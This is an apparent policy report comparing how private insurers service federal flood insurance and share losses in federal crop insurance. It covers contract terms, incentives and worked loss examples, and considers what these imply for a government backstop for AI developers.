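# Private insurers as servicing agents in US federal flood and crop insurance, and what they imply for government cover of AI developers

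## What private insurers do in federal flood and crop insurance

The United States government runs large flood and crop insurance programs, but private insurers usually sell the policies and handle the claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manages the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which dates from 1968 and covers homes and other buildings against flood. The Risk Management Agency (RMA) of the Department of Agriculture manages federal crop insurance, which dates from 1938 and covers farmers against poor harvests and falling prices. The government pays all insured flood losses and shares insured crop losses with the insurers.

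A servicing agent is a private company that sells, administers or settles insurance for which someone else bears all or most of the losses. Flood insurers fit this definition exactly. Crop insurers do much the same work, but they have capital at risk, meaning they lose their own money when insured losses are high.

The difference would matter if the government gave AI developers a backstop (a promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers) and relied on private insurers, or on the reinsurers that insure them, to judge how risky each developer is. Those companies might not judge the risk carefully if none of their own capital were at stake.

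### Five tasks and who does them

Every insurance policy involves five tasks: setting the price, selecting the risks, selling the policy, adjusting claims (inspecting the damage and working out how much is owed under the policy) and bearing the losses. Pricing and selection make up most of underwriting, which means judging a risk and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions.

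In ordinary private insurance, one company controls all five tasks. It may pay agents to sell policies, and may buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to pass on part of its losses. But if it misjudges the risk of insuring a driver or a warehouse, it generally bears at least some of the resulting loss. The two federal programs divide these tasks differently.

| Task | Ordinary private insurance | Federal flood insurance | Federal crop insurance |
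|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the price | Insurer | FEMA | Department of Agriculture |
| Selecting risks | Insurer | Hardly anyone: FEMA must accept nearly every property in a participating community | Insurer must accept every eligible farmer, but chooses which policies to pass largely to the government |
| Selling | Insurer and its agents | Private insurers, and a FEMA contractor | Private insurers and their agents |
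| Adjusting claims | Insurer | Private insurers, and a FEMA contractor | Private insurers |
| Bearing losses | Insurer and any reinsurer | The NFIP alone | Private insurers and the government |

Customers can get federal flood insurance by two routes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Under the Write Your Own (WYO) arrangement, private insurers issue federal policies in their own names. In spring 2025, 47 such companies accounted for 87.6% of policies, and a contractor called the direct servicing agent handled the other 12.4%. The terms and the premium are the same by either route. A WYO company cannot turn away a house because it looks likely to flood. FEMA can refuse only properties that a state or community has declared in violation of its floodplain rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's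 *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). WYO companies therefore do very little underwriting. Before the sale, they mainly have to record the building's details correctly, such as its foundation type and elevation, because FEMA's price depends on them. They have most of their discretion when they adjust claims.

Crop insurers have somewhat more to decide. *Crop Insurance* (2023), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the Department of Agriculture sets the premium rates and that a company must offer policies to all eligible farmers in any state where it operates. After the sale, the company can place the policies it considers riskier in a fund where the government takes most of the gain or loss. Insurers call passing a policy's premium and risk to a reinsurer in this way "ceding". The company's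 choice affects who pays if the farm does badly, but doesn't change the farmer's cover or its price.

A WYO company bears none of the insured losses on the flood policies that carry its name. A reinsurer takes over losses from an insurer, so a WYO company is neither a reinsurer of the flood program nor an insurer that the government reinsures. It is easily mistaken for one or the other because its name is on the policy, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many buyers may not realize they are buying insurance from FEMA. The word "underwrite" adds to the confusion, since people in the trade also use it to mean "bear the risk", and in that sense the NFIP underwrites flood policies.

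In crop insurance, the government is the reinsurer and the private company is the insurer. The company has a retention, the share of the loss that it keeps. GAO calculated that from 2011 through 2022 the companies kept about 79% of all premiums, along with the associated potential for gain or loss. They made money in every year except 2012, when there was a severe drought and they lost money.

### Why the division of tasks matters

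In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) and cannot fully see how well the agent does the work. Here the government is the principal and the insurer is the agent. FEMA can count the policies a company sells and add up the claims it pays, but it cannot watch every adjuster decide whether floodwater ruined the kitchen cabinets, and an inflated payment looks much like a correct one in the accounts.

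In the early years, the government paid private insurers to service crop and flood policies without knowing what the work cost them. GAO's *Information on the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's 1983 Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (1983) found that the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, the government-owned body that finances crop insurance, did not require companies to report their actual costs and had no audit procedures to check their bills. When GAO reviewed Write Your Own as it stood in September 1986, it found that flood insurers did not have to keep records of their actual costs either. GAO still thought that most of the flood companies had performed satisfactorily, and the lack of cost data is not evidence of careless work.

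Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A farmer who is fully insured against crop failure has less reason to spend money on controlling pests. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026) explains that every federal crop policy has a deductible for this reason, so the farmer bears the first part of any loss. Similarly, an insurer that passes on the whole of a loss has less reason to pay for a second inspection of a doubtful claim, unless something else, such as an audit or the fear of losing the contract, makes it worthwhile.

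Adverse selection occurs when the people most at risk are the most likely to buy insurance. A family on a riverbank is keener to buy flood insurance than a family on a hill, so an insurer that charges both the same price tends to attract mostly riverbank families. Premiums then have to rise, which makes the policy an even worse deal for the family on the hill. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (2016) lists this among the reasons private insurers stopped offering flood insurance. Insurers usually guard against adverse selection through careful underwriting, which lets them distinguish between the two houses and charge different prices or decline to cover one.

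### How the two arrangements arose

Private companies sold flood insurance in the United States from 1895 until the Mississippi floods of 1927 and further losses in 1928 drove them out of the business, according to the National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015). A single flood can strike a whole region, so an insurer with many policies there needs very large reserves. In 1951 President Truman proposed private flood insurance with government reinsurance, but Congress did not pass it. A 1956 law created a federal program, but Congress never funded it, and the agency in charge closed the following year.

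The National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 allowed two designs, described in GAO's *HUD's Determination To Convert from Industry to Government Operation* (1978). Part A was an industry program with federal financial assistance, and Part B was a government program with industry assistance. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), then responsible for flood insurance, had to begin with Part A.

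The industry accordingly formed a pool. *Troubled Waters* (Knowles and Kunreuther 2014) records that it began with 89 companies and $42 million in pledges. The committee report on an earlier version of the bill, *National Flood Insurance Act of 1967*, had set out two ways for a company to take part. It could commit its own capital and share in the losses and expenses, or it could join on a "nonrisk basis" and earn fees as a fiscal agent for selling and servicing policies. The second option was meant to let in small companies with little capital. The Treasury was to make up the difference where the law held premiums below the true risk, lend to the pool in bad years and act as reinsurer in a catastrophe. The first federal flood program was more like today's crop insurance than today's flood insurance, because it put private capital at risk with a government backstop.

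Few people bought federal flood insurance at first. When Tropical Storm Agnes hit the East Coast in June 1972, there were only 95,000 policies nationwide, and they covered less than 1% of the insurable damage. The next year Congress made flood insurance compulsory for flood-prone properties with federally backed mortgages, and the program began to grow.

In November 1977 HUD decided to switch to Part B. The Heritage Foundation's *National Flood Insurance* (1977), written that month in defense of the industry pool, called the partnership an "unqualified success". That is hard to reconcile with the figures for Agnes. The government took over setting the rates and bearing the risk, and in 1979 the program moved to the new FEMA.

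Private insurers came back in a different role through the Write Your Own program. NAMIC's *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, a position statement from a trade association of mutual insurers, dates the program to 1983 and gives its purpose as covering more homeowners. Insurers had customers and sales agents that FEMA lacked, and they received an allowance for their expenses. By September 1986 they had written over a million policies, about half of the total, and by 2008 their share was about 97%. At the time of the 1986 review, there was still a long-range goal of having the companies share the cost of claims, and the companies told GAO that premiums would have to rise first, but forty years later they still bear none of that cost.

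Unlike the flood program, which started with private capital at risk and later dropped it, the federal crop program started without any and added it later. Private crop insurance ventures before 1938 failed because bad weather ruins many farms over a wide area at once (Rosch 2021, *Federal Crop Insurance*). The federal program that followed began with wheat and had no private insurers. Its losses were so high that Congress confined it to limited areas in 1947. The Federal Crop Insurance Act of 1980 opened the program to all commodities and regions, introduced premium subsidies, and let private companies sell and service the policies, with the government reinsuring them. A 1996 law created the Risk Management Agency (RMA) and ended the Department of Agriculture's own sales wherever a private insurer was available.

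### Size and legal authority today

The NFIP has about 4.55 million policies, which provide more than $1.3 trillion of cover and bring in about $4.6 billion in premiums, fees and surcharges, according to August 2026 figures from the Congressional Research Service. The number of policies has fallen from 5.5 million in 2010 (Insurance Journal, *FEMA Launches Online Purchasing for Flood Insurance Policies*, 2026). Federal policies cover just 2.4% of the country's properties, according to an Associated Press analysis (Phillis and Wildeman, *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance*, 2026).

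A separate private market, in which insurers risk their own money, had 643,467 flood policies in May 2026. Unlike the NFIP, these insurers can refuse to cover a house, so the Congressional Research Service warns that a shift toward private cover could leave the government with the properties most likely to flood. The NFIP borrows from the Treasury when claims exceed its funds, and repays the loans from policyholders' premiums. It owed $22.5 billion in April 2025, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

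According to the Congressional Research Service, crop insurance covered more than 572 million acres in 2026, up from 311 million in 2017, and insured crops and livestock worth over $209 billion. The government paid about $15 billion of the premiums, or roughly 66%. Few companies share this business. Rosch counted sixteen in 2019, and by 2022 there were thirteen.

Crop insurance also has permanent authority, and the law provides "such sums as necessary" to finance it, while the NFIP depends on short extensions. *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026) counts 36 extensions since the end of fiscal year 2017. The latest was part of a stopgap spending law in September 2026 and runs through December 11, according to *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (NAHB, 2026), a notice from the home builders' association.

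*National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, as of December 7, 2026, Congress had not extended the program's authority again. Without a new law, that authority ends at 11:59 p.m. on Friday, December 11. WYO companies could then not sell new federal policies. Existing policies would stay in force until they expire, and FEMA could keep paying valid claims until its money ran out, but the lapse would cut the program's borrowing limit from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. The program previously lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during a government shutdown, and for two days in February 2026.

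## Who does the work and who pays the losses in flood insurance

FEMA and every WYO company sign the same contract each year, the Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement (the Arrangement). It sets out what the company does, where the money for claims comes from, and when the company must use its own money. FEMA's *Write Your Own Flood Insurance Company List* has 48 companies, down from the roughly 75 that GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2016) reported for September 2016.

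The current version of FEMA's *WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement*, for fiscal year 2027, has two different start dates. The date on the cover, December 1, 2026, is correct, but Article II.A still has the old date of October 1. Under eCFR's *§ 62.23 WYO Companies authorized*, FEMA must publish each year's terms at least six months before they take effect, so an October 1 start required publication by April 1. FEMA explained in a correction notice of May 19, *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP); Assistance to Private Sector Property Insurers* (2026), that it missed this deadline because funding for its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had lapsed. It published the terms on May 5 and then moved the start to December 1.

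The start date matters because FEMA pays a company under the contract only for applications, renewals and policy changes that the company accepts during the contract's term. The previous year's contract could fill at least part of the gap. Under FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP); Assistance to Private Sector Property Insurers* (2025), that contract ended "no earlier than" September 30, 2026, and FEMA could make companies continue for up to six months after a late publication.

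### From application to policy

A homeowner usually starts with an insurance agent, who sends the building's details to a WYO company. The company checks that the property is eligible, calculates the premium from FEMA's rates and issues the policy, normally within 15 business days. It must use the FEMA-approved Standard Flood Insurance Policy and can sell only in states where it is licensed for property insurance.

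FEMA also writes and revises the rules that the company applies. For example, the FEMA official who signs the Arrangement sent companies a memo notifying them of changes to the manual they use to issue policies (Asche, 2026, *NFIP Program Changes and Updated Guidance Effective December 1, 2026*).

A company has some choice over what business it takes. It can stop selling in a community if it notifies FEMA. If it rejects an application, which the regulation allows for, it must notify the insurance agent, who can place the house with another WYO company or with FEMA's direct servicing agent. The rejection changes who services the policy, but the NFIP still bears the flood risk.

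The homeowner's premium is federal money. The company keeps an allowance for its expenses and puts the rest in a separate bank account. It must send the Treasury whatever it does not need for current payments, including any interest. The company therefore can't build up a reserve in good years, as an ordinary insurer would, and doesn't need one to cover losses in bad years.

### From flood to payment

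After a flood, the homeowner reports the damage to the insurance agent, who tells the company, and the company sends an adjuster. The adjuster may be an employee or an independent contractor, but an independent adjuster needs a FEMA registration number or a place in the Flood Adjuster Capacity Program. The adjuster inspects the house, estimates the loss, and sends the company a report with worksheets and photographs.

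The company's claims department must then check that the adjuster has interpreted the coverage correctly and recommended a reasonable payment. The regulation also requires the company to try to detect fraud. These checks matter to FEMA because the company's payment binds the agency.

The Arrangement sets exact standards for the speed of claims handling. The company has seven business days to examine the file after it receives the final report, and another seven to process the payment. Its claims may take up to 45 days on average from the first notice of a loss to the end of the examination. The same article sets only a general standard for quality, "the highest reasonably attainable" in the insurance and data processing field. FEMA checks for errors later, under the audit and review procedures that make up its Financial Control Plan.

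Under Article IV.D, the company pays the claim from the separate account. If that account is empty, the company withdraws money from the National Flood Insurance Fund, the federal fund that receives premiums and pays claims and expenses. Under Article V, it may withdraw money daily if necessary, but only after it has used up its premium income. Each withdrawal must be as close as possible in time to the payments it covers.

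A homeowner who disagrees with the company's decision can appeal to FEMA, which can overturn a denial, or sue the company. The government is not a proper party to the lawsuit, because the company is solely responsible for its obligations under the policy. The company has to defend the case, but FEMA normally covers the damages and legal costs.

### What a $100,000 claim costs the company

Suppose a flood causes $100,000 of insured damage after the deductible, and the company's separate account holds $60,000 in premiums. The company pays $60,000 from the account and withdraws the other $40,000 from the National Flood Insurance Fund, so it loses none of its own money. FEMA also reimburses the adjuster's fee according to a fixed schedule.

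Now suppose the adjuster overestimates the damage by $10,000 and the claims department misses the mistake.

| | Correct payment | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner receives | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| From the separate account of federal money | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| From the National Flood Insurance Fund | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| From the company's own money | $0 | $0 |

An ordinary insurer without reinsurance would lose $100,000 on the flood and another $10,000 on the mistake, so it would have good reason to spend, say, $500 on a second inspection that might catch the mistake. If a WYO company catches the same mistake, the NFIP gets the whole $10,000 saving.

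Insurers' accounting rules treat this arrangement differently, though the economic result is the same. GAO notes that companies must report WYO policies as their own insurance, with reinsurance ceded to FEMA, so in the accounts a WYO company looks like an insurer that has passed all of its risk to a government reinsurer.

### What happens if federal money runs out

If there isn't enough federal money for claims, Article VI.A requires FEMA to tell the companies to stop paying until there is. The companies do not have to pay claims from their own funds in the meantime, so homeowners would have to wait for their money.

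The NFIP keeps enough cash for ordinary years but relies on borrowing for extreme ones. In September 2025 it had $601 million in the National Flood Insurance Fund and $1.141 billion in a reserve fund, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It paid about $19 million in claims in the last three months of that year. In 2025 it could still borrow about $7.9 billion. Policyholders repay this debt, so the private insurers do not share the cost of a catastrophe when it happens or afterward.

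This system would be under the most strain if a major flood struck while the program's authority had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service explains that the borrowing limit would fall to $1 billion, so FEMA would have to pay claims as premiums came in. Companies would still have to adjust claims on existing policies, because the Arrangement would continue to apply to them.

### When a company has to use its own money

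A WYO company can still lose money if it spends more on selling and servicing policies than FEMA's allowance covers. It may also have to pay for certain mistakes and misconduct, and it can lose its place in the program.

| Event | What the company can lose | Article |
|---|---|---|
| An insurance agent or broker is negligent or makes an error | Damages and legal costs | IV.E.3.a |
| The company acts significantly outside the Arrangement, for example by recklessly disregarding its duties | Damages and legal costs | IV.E.3.b |
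| The company breaches FEMA's litigation manual | Damages and legal costs | IV.E.3.d |
| The company fails to answer a lawsuit, or is late in moving a case from state to federal court | Damages and legal costs | IV.E.3.g and h |
| The company lacks the documents FEMA requires for a payment | Possibly the whole payment | IV.D.2 |
| The company leaves a mortgage lender it knew about out of a claim payment | The additional payment due to the lender | VIII.B |
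| The company submits a false or fraudulent claim for federal money | Liability under the False Claims Act | VI.E |
| FEMA cancels the contract or does not renew it | Future flood business and the cost of handing over policies | II.D and II.E |

In the example above, suppose the company pays the whole $100,000 to the homeowner even though it knows a bank holds a mortgage on the house. If the bank later proves it was entitled to $40,000, the company must pay that amount from its own funds, not from premiums or other federal money. It must also protect the government against any claim by the bank.

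FEMA can also refuse to pay when its interests differ from the company's, including over litigation strategy and settlement. This could discourage a company from settling a case that FEMA wants to fight. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 Changes to the NFIP WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement*, FEMA added the two court-deadline rules for fiscal year 2026 and described them as clarifications.

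Nearly all these costs depend on whether the company follows the rules, and hardly at all on how risky the insured houses are. A company with 10,000 policies along a river could lose no money on claims in a severe flood. Even a company with only ten policies, all on a hill, could face a large bill if its lawyer missed a deadline. The table also lists no cost to the company when an adjuster honestly overestimates the damage and documents the estimate properly. A company therefore has a strong financial reason to keep good files and follow the litigation manual, but a weaker one to question a generous, well-documented estimate.

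The threat of losing the contract covers a wider range of conduct. FEMA can cancel on 30 days' notice for fraud, unpaid debts or a material failure to follow its rules. It also reviews companies before renewing their contracts, and warned in its 2025 notice that past participation does not guarantee approval. A company that leaves may have to keep doing some or all of the work for up to 48 months, and FEMA won't reimburse the cost of transferring the business. How much the threat influences a company depends on the profit the company expects from flood policies and whether it believes FEMA would drop it.

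Companies also have reputations to protect. Some told GAO that federal flood insurance suits them as part of a full range of products, provided it does not bring undue financial or reputational risk. A homeowner who feels cheated on a flood claim might move their car and home insurance elsewhere. But concern for reputation mainly discourages underpaying and slow service, since few customers would complain about being overpaid.

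### How little underwriting remains

FEMA sets the price and the terms, so a WYO company's job in underwriting is mostly to apply them accurately, and its mistakes cost it little. If an insurance agent enters the wrong foundation type and the premium comes out $300 too low, the NFIP collects too little for the risk, while the company loses only its percentage allowance on the missing $300.

The program sometimes makes up for poor information by charging more. Under its Mortgage Portfolio Protection Program, lenders can buy flood cover for houses whose owners have ignored repeated notices to insure them. The WYO company knows little about these buildings, so the policies carry special high rates. An ordinary underwriter might instead send someone to look at the house or decline to cover it.

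The regulation also directs companies to encourage their existing customers to buy federal flood policies, and each company must give FEMA a marketing plan that forecasts its growth. FEMA can pay a bonus for growth, but the contract has no reward for identifying a bad risk. This makes sense for a program meant to get more homes insured, but it gives companies little reason to develop better ways of judging flood risk. One of FEMA's original goals for WYO in 1983 was to give the industry direct operating experience with flood insurance. The program has given companies that experience in selling policies and adjusting claims, but not in setting prices.

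Some WYO companies also sell private flood policies, which they have to underwrite themselves. The Arrangement requires these companies to keep the two businesses financially separate and forbids them to use non-public NFIP data in the private one.

The flood program shows how carefully insurers record facts and settle claims when someone else pays. It can't show whether insurers without capital at risk would select and price risks carefully, because FEMA makes nearly all of those decisions. This makes it useful but incomplete evidence about how a government backstop for AI developers would work. Unless the government could set its own prices and conditions for each developer, it would have to rely on insurers for judgments that WYO companies have never had to make.

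### The vendors behind the companies

Vendors do much of the work that the Arrangement assigns to insurers. GAO examined ten companies that together wrote about three quarters of WYO premiums in 2014, and all of them used vendors to some extent. Most hired independent firms, while the others used an affiliated company. Many handed over policy administration, claims and reporting. Others used only the vendor's software and kept control of underwriting and claims.

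Vendors generally receive a percentage of premiums plus a payment for handling claims, so they typically bear none of the insured losses either. GAO found that the percentage of premiums paid to vendors differed by two points or more between companies, and that some companies paid up to twice as much as others for claims handling. Three companies paid affiliated vendors a total of about $80 million in 2014. GAO did not determine how much of that was profit, and one company said it does not make that information public.

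Insurers' use of vendors adds another layer to the principal-agent problem. FEMA relies on an insurer, the insurer relies on a vendor, and an independent adjuster may inspect the house. The insurer's name is on the policy, but most homeowners will never have heard of the vendor, so the vendor has less reason to protect its reputation with them. It can still lose business if insurers are unhappy with its work.

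FEMA contracts only with the insurer. Vendors and independent adjusters have no rights under the Arrangement, and the insurer must ensure that they follow FEMA's rules. A company applying to join WYO has long had to identify the work others would do for it. Since fiscal year 2026, each company that uses a vendor has also had to submit a vendor oversight plan as part of its yearly operations plan. The oversight plan must list the vendor's tasks and describe how the company will check that the vendor complies with the law and FEMA's rules. For the contract that began on December 1, 2026, companies have 90 days, until March 1, 2027, to submit the oversight plan.

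FEMA can see from the new plan which firm does what, which is useful when several firms handle one claim. However, the Arrangement does not specify how many files an insurer must check or how it should measure a vendor's accuracy, and it does not require vendors to repay the cost of their mistakes. An insurer could require repayment in its own contract with a vendor, but it has little financial reason to do so for overpaid claims, since the money belongs to the NFIP.

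## How insurers and the government share losses in crop insurance

Unlike a WYO company, a crop insurer that overpays a claim usually loses some of its own money. How much it loses depends on the Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA), the yearly contract by which the Department of Agriculture reinsures private crop insurers and sets their pay. The current version, the Risk Management Agency's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (2026), took effect on July 1, 2026. It divides gains and losses in four steps:

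1. The company places each policy in one of two funds.
2. It keeps part of the premium and risk in each fund, within set limits, and cedes the rest to the government.
3. It shares the gain or loss on the part it keeps with the government, according to a sliding scale.
4. It passes 6.5% of its overall gain or loss to the government.

### What a company must insure

A company must accept every eligible farmer at RMA's rates, and it must offer the standard plans for all insurable crops in any state where it sells crop insurance. It generally can't cancel a policy while the farmer remains eligible and the company still sells in that state. The Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *Renegotiation of the Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) for Federal Crop Insurance* explains that this rule stops companies from "cherry-picking" the most profitable policies. Companies can still choose not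 to sell in a state.

The SRA defines "underwriting" very narrowly, as checking that a policy meets the conditions for federal cover. The agreement for 2010 had a broader definition, under which the company determined the terms for accepting a risk. Today a company mainly uses its own judgment about a farm's risk after the sale, when it chooses a fund for the policy.

### Choosing a fund

The company places policies it expects to do badly in the Assigned Risk Fund. It keeps 20% of the fund's premiums and claims in each state and cedes the other 80%. The fund can hold at most 75% of the company's premiums in a state, and any excess moves to the other fund.

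The Commercial Fund is for policies the company expects to do well, and it also receives every policy the company does not place elsewhere. The company must keep at least 35% of this fund in each state and can keep up to 100%, in steps of five percentage points.

A company has about a month after the sales deadline to move a policy to the Assigned Risk Fund. It can look at the area's past claims and the weather forecast before deciding. It needs the government's advance approval to delegate this decision to anyone other than its managing general agent, a firm that runs insurance business on its behalf.

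### The sliding scale

The company's share of the gain or loss depends on its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. At 100% the fund breaks even. The company calculates the ratio separately for each fund in each state, so a disaster in Kansas does not change its share of losses in Ohio.

The scale works like income tax brackets, with a different share for each band. The Commercial Fund has one set of shares for five Corn Belt states (Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska) and another for the rest of the country.

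| Band of the loss ratio | Assigned Risk Fund | Commercial Fund, Corn Belt | Commercial Fund, other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain: below 50% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Gain: 50% to 65% | 13.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Gain: 65% to 100% | 22.5% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Loss: 100% to 160% | 7.5% | 65% | 42.5% |
| Loss: 160% to 220% | 6% | 45% | 20% |
| Loss: 220% to 500% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Loss: above 500% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

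These percentages apply only to the part of the fund the company has kept. For example, in the first band of losses in the Assigned Risk Fund, the company bears 7.5% of the losses on its 20% share, or 1.5% of the total loss.

The Corn Belt has its own terms because its losses follow an unusual pattern. The Risk Management Agency's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement Frequently Asked Questions* (2010) compares Iowa with Texas, using crop yields from 1958 to 2009 and premium rates at which each state would have broken even over that period. Iowa has long runs of good years and an occasional catastrophe, while Texas has smaller losses much more often. Under the previous agreement, which had the same terms for every state, a company would have earned an average return of 17.5% in Iowa and 7.2% in Texas. In Iowa, it would have kept much of the gain in good years, and the government would have paid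 for most of the losses in catastrophic ones.

### The quota share

The company adds up its results for both funds in all states and passes 6.5% of the total gain or loss to the government. This is the agreement's "net book quota share", which RMA introduced in 2005 at 5%. Officials told GAO that it was meant to reduce the program's cost by moving some of the companies' gains to the government. The industry has called it a tax on underwriting income that also crowds out private reinsurance.

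In a year when the companies make a combined gain, the government returns part of the quota share, equal to 1.5% of that gain. The money goes to companies that sell in 17 states where crop insurance has been less available, such as Maine and Nevada.

A company pays its share of losses monthly but receives its gains later. The government will pay gains for the year ending June 2027 no earlier than October 2028. A company therefore needs enough cash to get through a bad season, and it must show RMA that it could cope with large losses nationwide.

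### What has changed since 2011

RMA last renegotiated the SRA in 2010, and the main risk-sharing terms have stayed the same since the 2011 agreement. RMA's 2010 description includes the same two funds, three groups of states and 6.5% quota share with its 1.5% return. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Crop Insurance and Private Sector Delivery*, a 2016 study by former Department of Agriculture chief economist Joseph Glauber, also gives the same 65% share of the first band of losses in the Corn Belt. The latest revisions all concern the subsidy for the companies' expenses, according to RMA's *2026/2027 Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) and 2027 Livestock Price Reinsurance Agreement (LPRA)*, a notice to insurers.

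The larger changes came earlier. In the 1980s the companies bore little risk. The 1992 agreement let them sort policies into funds, and they accepted a larger share of the losses in return for a larger share of the gains. Under the 1993 and 1995 agreements, they absorbed 30% of losses between 100% and 160% of premiums, less than half of today's share in the Corn Belt.

### A good year and a drought

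Suppose an Iowa company has $1 million of premium in each fund and keeps all of the Commercial Fund. Companies probably do keep nearly all of that fund. A company that placed a fifth of its premiums in the Assigned Risk Fund and kept all the rest would retain about 79% of its premiums after the quota share, the same share that companies as a whole kept from 2011 through 2022.

In a good year, claims are half of premiums, so each fund gains $500,000. In the Commercial Fund, the company keeps 75% of the first $350,000 and 40% of the other $150,000, which comes to $322,500. In a drought, claims are three times premiums, so each fund loses $2 million. In the Commercial Fund, the company bears 65% of the first $600,000, 45% of the next $600,000 and 10% of the last $800,000, which comes to $740,000.

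| | Company, good year | Government, good year | Company, drought | Government, drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Fund | +$322,500 | +$177,500 | −$740,000 | −$1,260,000 |
| Assigned Risk Fund | +$19,800 | +$480,200 | −$21,000 | −$1,979,000 |
| Quota share | −$22,250 | +$22,250 | +$49,465 | −$49,465 |
| Total | +$320,050 | +$679,950 | −$711,535 | −$3,288,465 |

The company gets about a third of the combined gain in the good year and bears less than a fifth of the combined loss in the drought. It needs a little more than two such good years to cover its loss from one drought. Almost all of its risk is in the Commercial Fund. In the Assigned Risk Fund, a $2 million drought loss costs the company only $21,000.

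The result depends on the state and on how much of the fund the company keeps. In Texas, a company with the same Commercial Fund would gain $401,250 in the good year and lose $415,000 in the drought, before the quota share. An Iowa company that kept only 35% of the fund would gain $112,875 or lose $259,000.

Actual results have followed a similar pattern. In 2009, under the previous agreement, premiums exceeded claims by $3.7 billion and the companies received $2.3 billion of that, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In the 2012 drought, the program lost $6.3 billion, of which the companies bore $1.3 billion.

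Even these figures overstate what some companies stand to lose, because a company can buy private reinsurance for the losses it has kept. GAO found that 11 of the 13 companies passed part of their retained premiums and risk to private reinsurers in 2022.

### What an overpaid claim costs the company

One reason for making companies share losses was to encourage them to adjust claims more carefully. According to an industry document cited by GAO, companies have money at risk on every policy and so have a financial reason to reduce fraudulent claims. That is nearly always true, but the amount at risk varies enormously.

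If the Iowa crop insurer makes the same mistake as in the flood example, a $10,000 overpayment that a $500 second inspection might catch, the cost to the insurer depends on the fund and that year's loss ratio. The figures below are after the quota share and exclude any penalty for breaking RMA's rules.

| Loss ratio for the year | Policy in the Commercial Fund | Policy in the Assigned Risk Fund |
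|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | $470 | $60 |
| 50% to 65% | $3,740 | $250 |
| 65% to 100% | $7,010 | $420 |
| 100% to 160% | $6,080 | $140 |
| 160% to 220% | $4,210 | $110 |
| 220% to 500% | $940 | $60 |
| Above 500% | $0 | $0 |

In an ordinary year, the second inspection is clearly worth paying for if the policy is in the Commercial Fund. In the Assigned Risk Fund, it is never worth $500 to the company, even if it is certain to catch the mistake. The company also has a weak incentive to inspect in a severe drought, when it has the most claims to check and the government pays for most of them.

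Companies may not respond exactly to these financial incentives. An adjuster in July does not know what the season's final loss ratio will be, and a company may use the same procedures for every claim. Glauber found that hardly any empirical work had tested whether sharing losses makes crop insurers do more to prevent fraud and abuse.

### How well companies sort the risks

According to GAO, from 2011 through 2022 the companies gained a net $17.2 billion on the premiums they kept, while the government lost a net $1.2 billion on the premiums they ceded to it. That is a gain of about 16 cents per dollar kept and a loss of about 4 cents per dollar ceded. One possible explanation is that companies judge risk well when their own money is exposed.

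However, the gap reflects more than the companies' skill in choosing funds. Premiums generally exceeded claims in this period, with an average loss ratio of 85% from 2011 through 2021, so a company that chose funds at random would probably have made money too. The sliding scale also favors the companies. Suppose a Texas company keeps $1 million of premium a year in the Commercial Fund and has a loss ratio of 80% one year and 120% the next. Premiums and claims balance over the two years, but before the quota share, the company keeps $195,000 of the $200,000 gain and bears only $85,000 of the $200,000 loss. GAO attributes the government's loss only partly to the higher risk of the ceded policies.

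Glauber's study has better evidence, because it compares the loss ratios of the two funds before any sharing between the companies and the government. The Assigned Risk Fund had the higher loss ratio in 22 of the 24 years from 1992 through 2015, and its simple average was 1.24, compared with 0.83 for the Commercial Fund. The ratios would have been about the same if companies had assigned policies to the funds at random.

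Companies can therefore tell which policies RMA has priced too low. A risky farm can be worth insuring if the premium is high enough, but the premiums on policies in the Assigned Risk Fund did not cover the claims.

The sorting may not take much investigation, though. GAO says that companies choose a fund based on the crop, the state and the type of policy, and that the riskier policies include those in areas with frequent drought or flooding. A company could do much of this sorting from past claims, without visiting a farm. The results are good evidence that insurers with capital at risk use the information they have, but weaker evidence that they gather more.

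The two exceptions were 1993 and 2012, when widespread crop losses hit the Corn Belt. In 1993 the Commercial Fund had a loss ratio of 2.63, against 1.82 for the Assigned Risk Fund, and in 2012 the figures were 1.64 and 1.28. Companies had placed much of their Corn Belt business in the Commercial Fund because that business did well in most years.

This may have been a reasonable decision. When the government pays for most of an extreme loss, it can make sense for a company to keep policies that are profitable in nine years out of ten and disastrous in the tenth. As a result, the companies' choices are poor evidence of which farms are most exposed to a catastrophe. That matters for AI developers, because a government backstop would mainly cover rare and very large losses. An insurer whose own losses were capped well below that level would have good reason to study ordinary claims, but much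 less reason to study extreme ones.

### Who benefits from the sorting

The second reading is that companies use their skill to pass bad risks to the government. The evidence supports this too, and both readings can be true.

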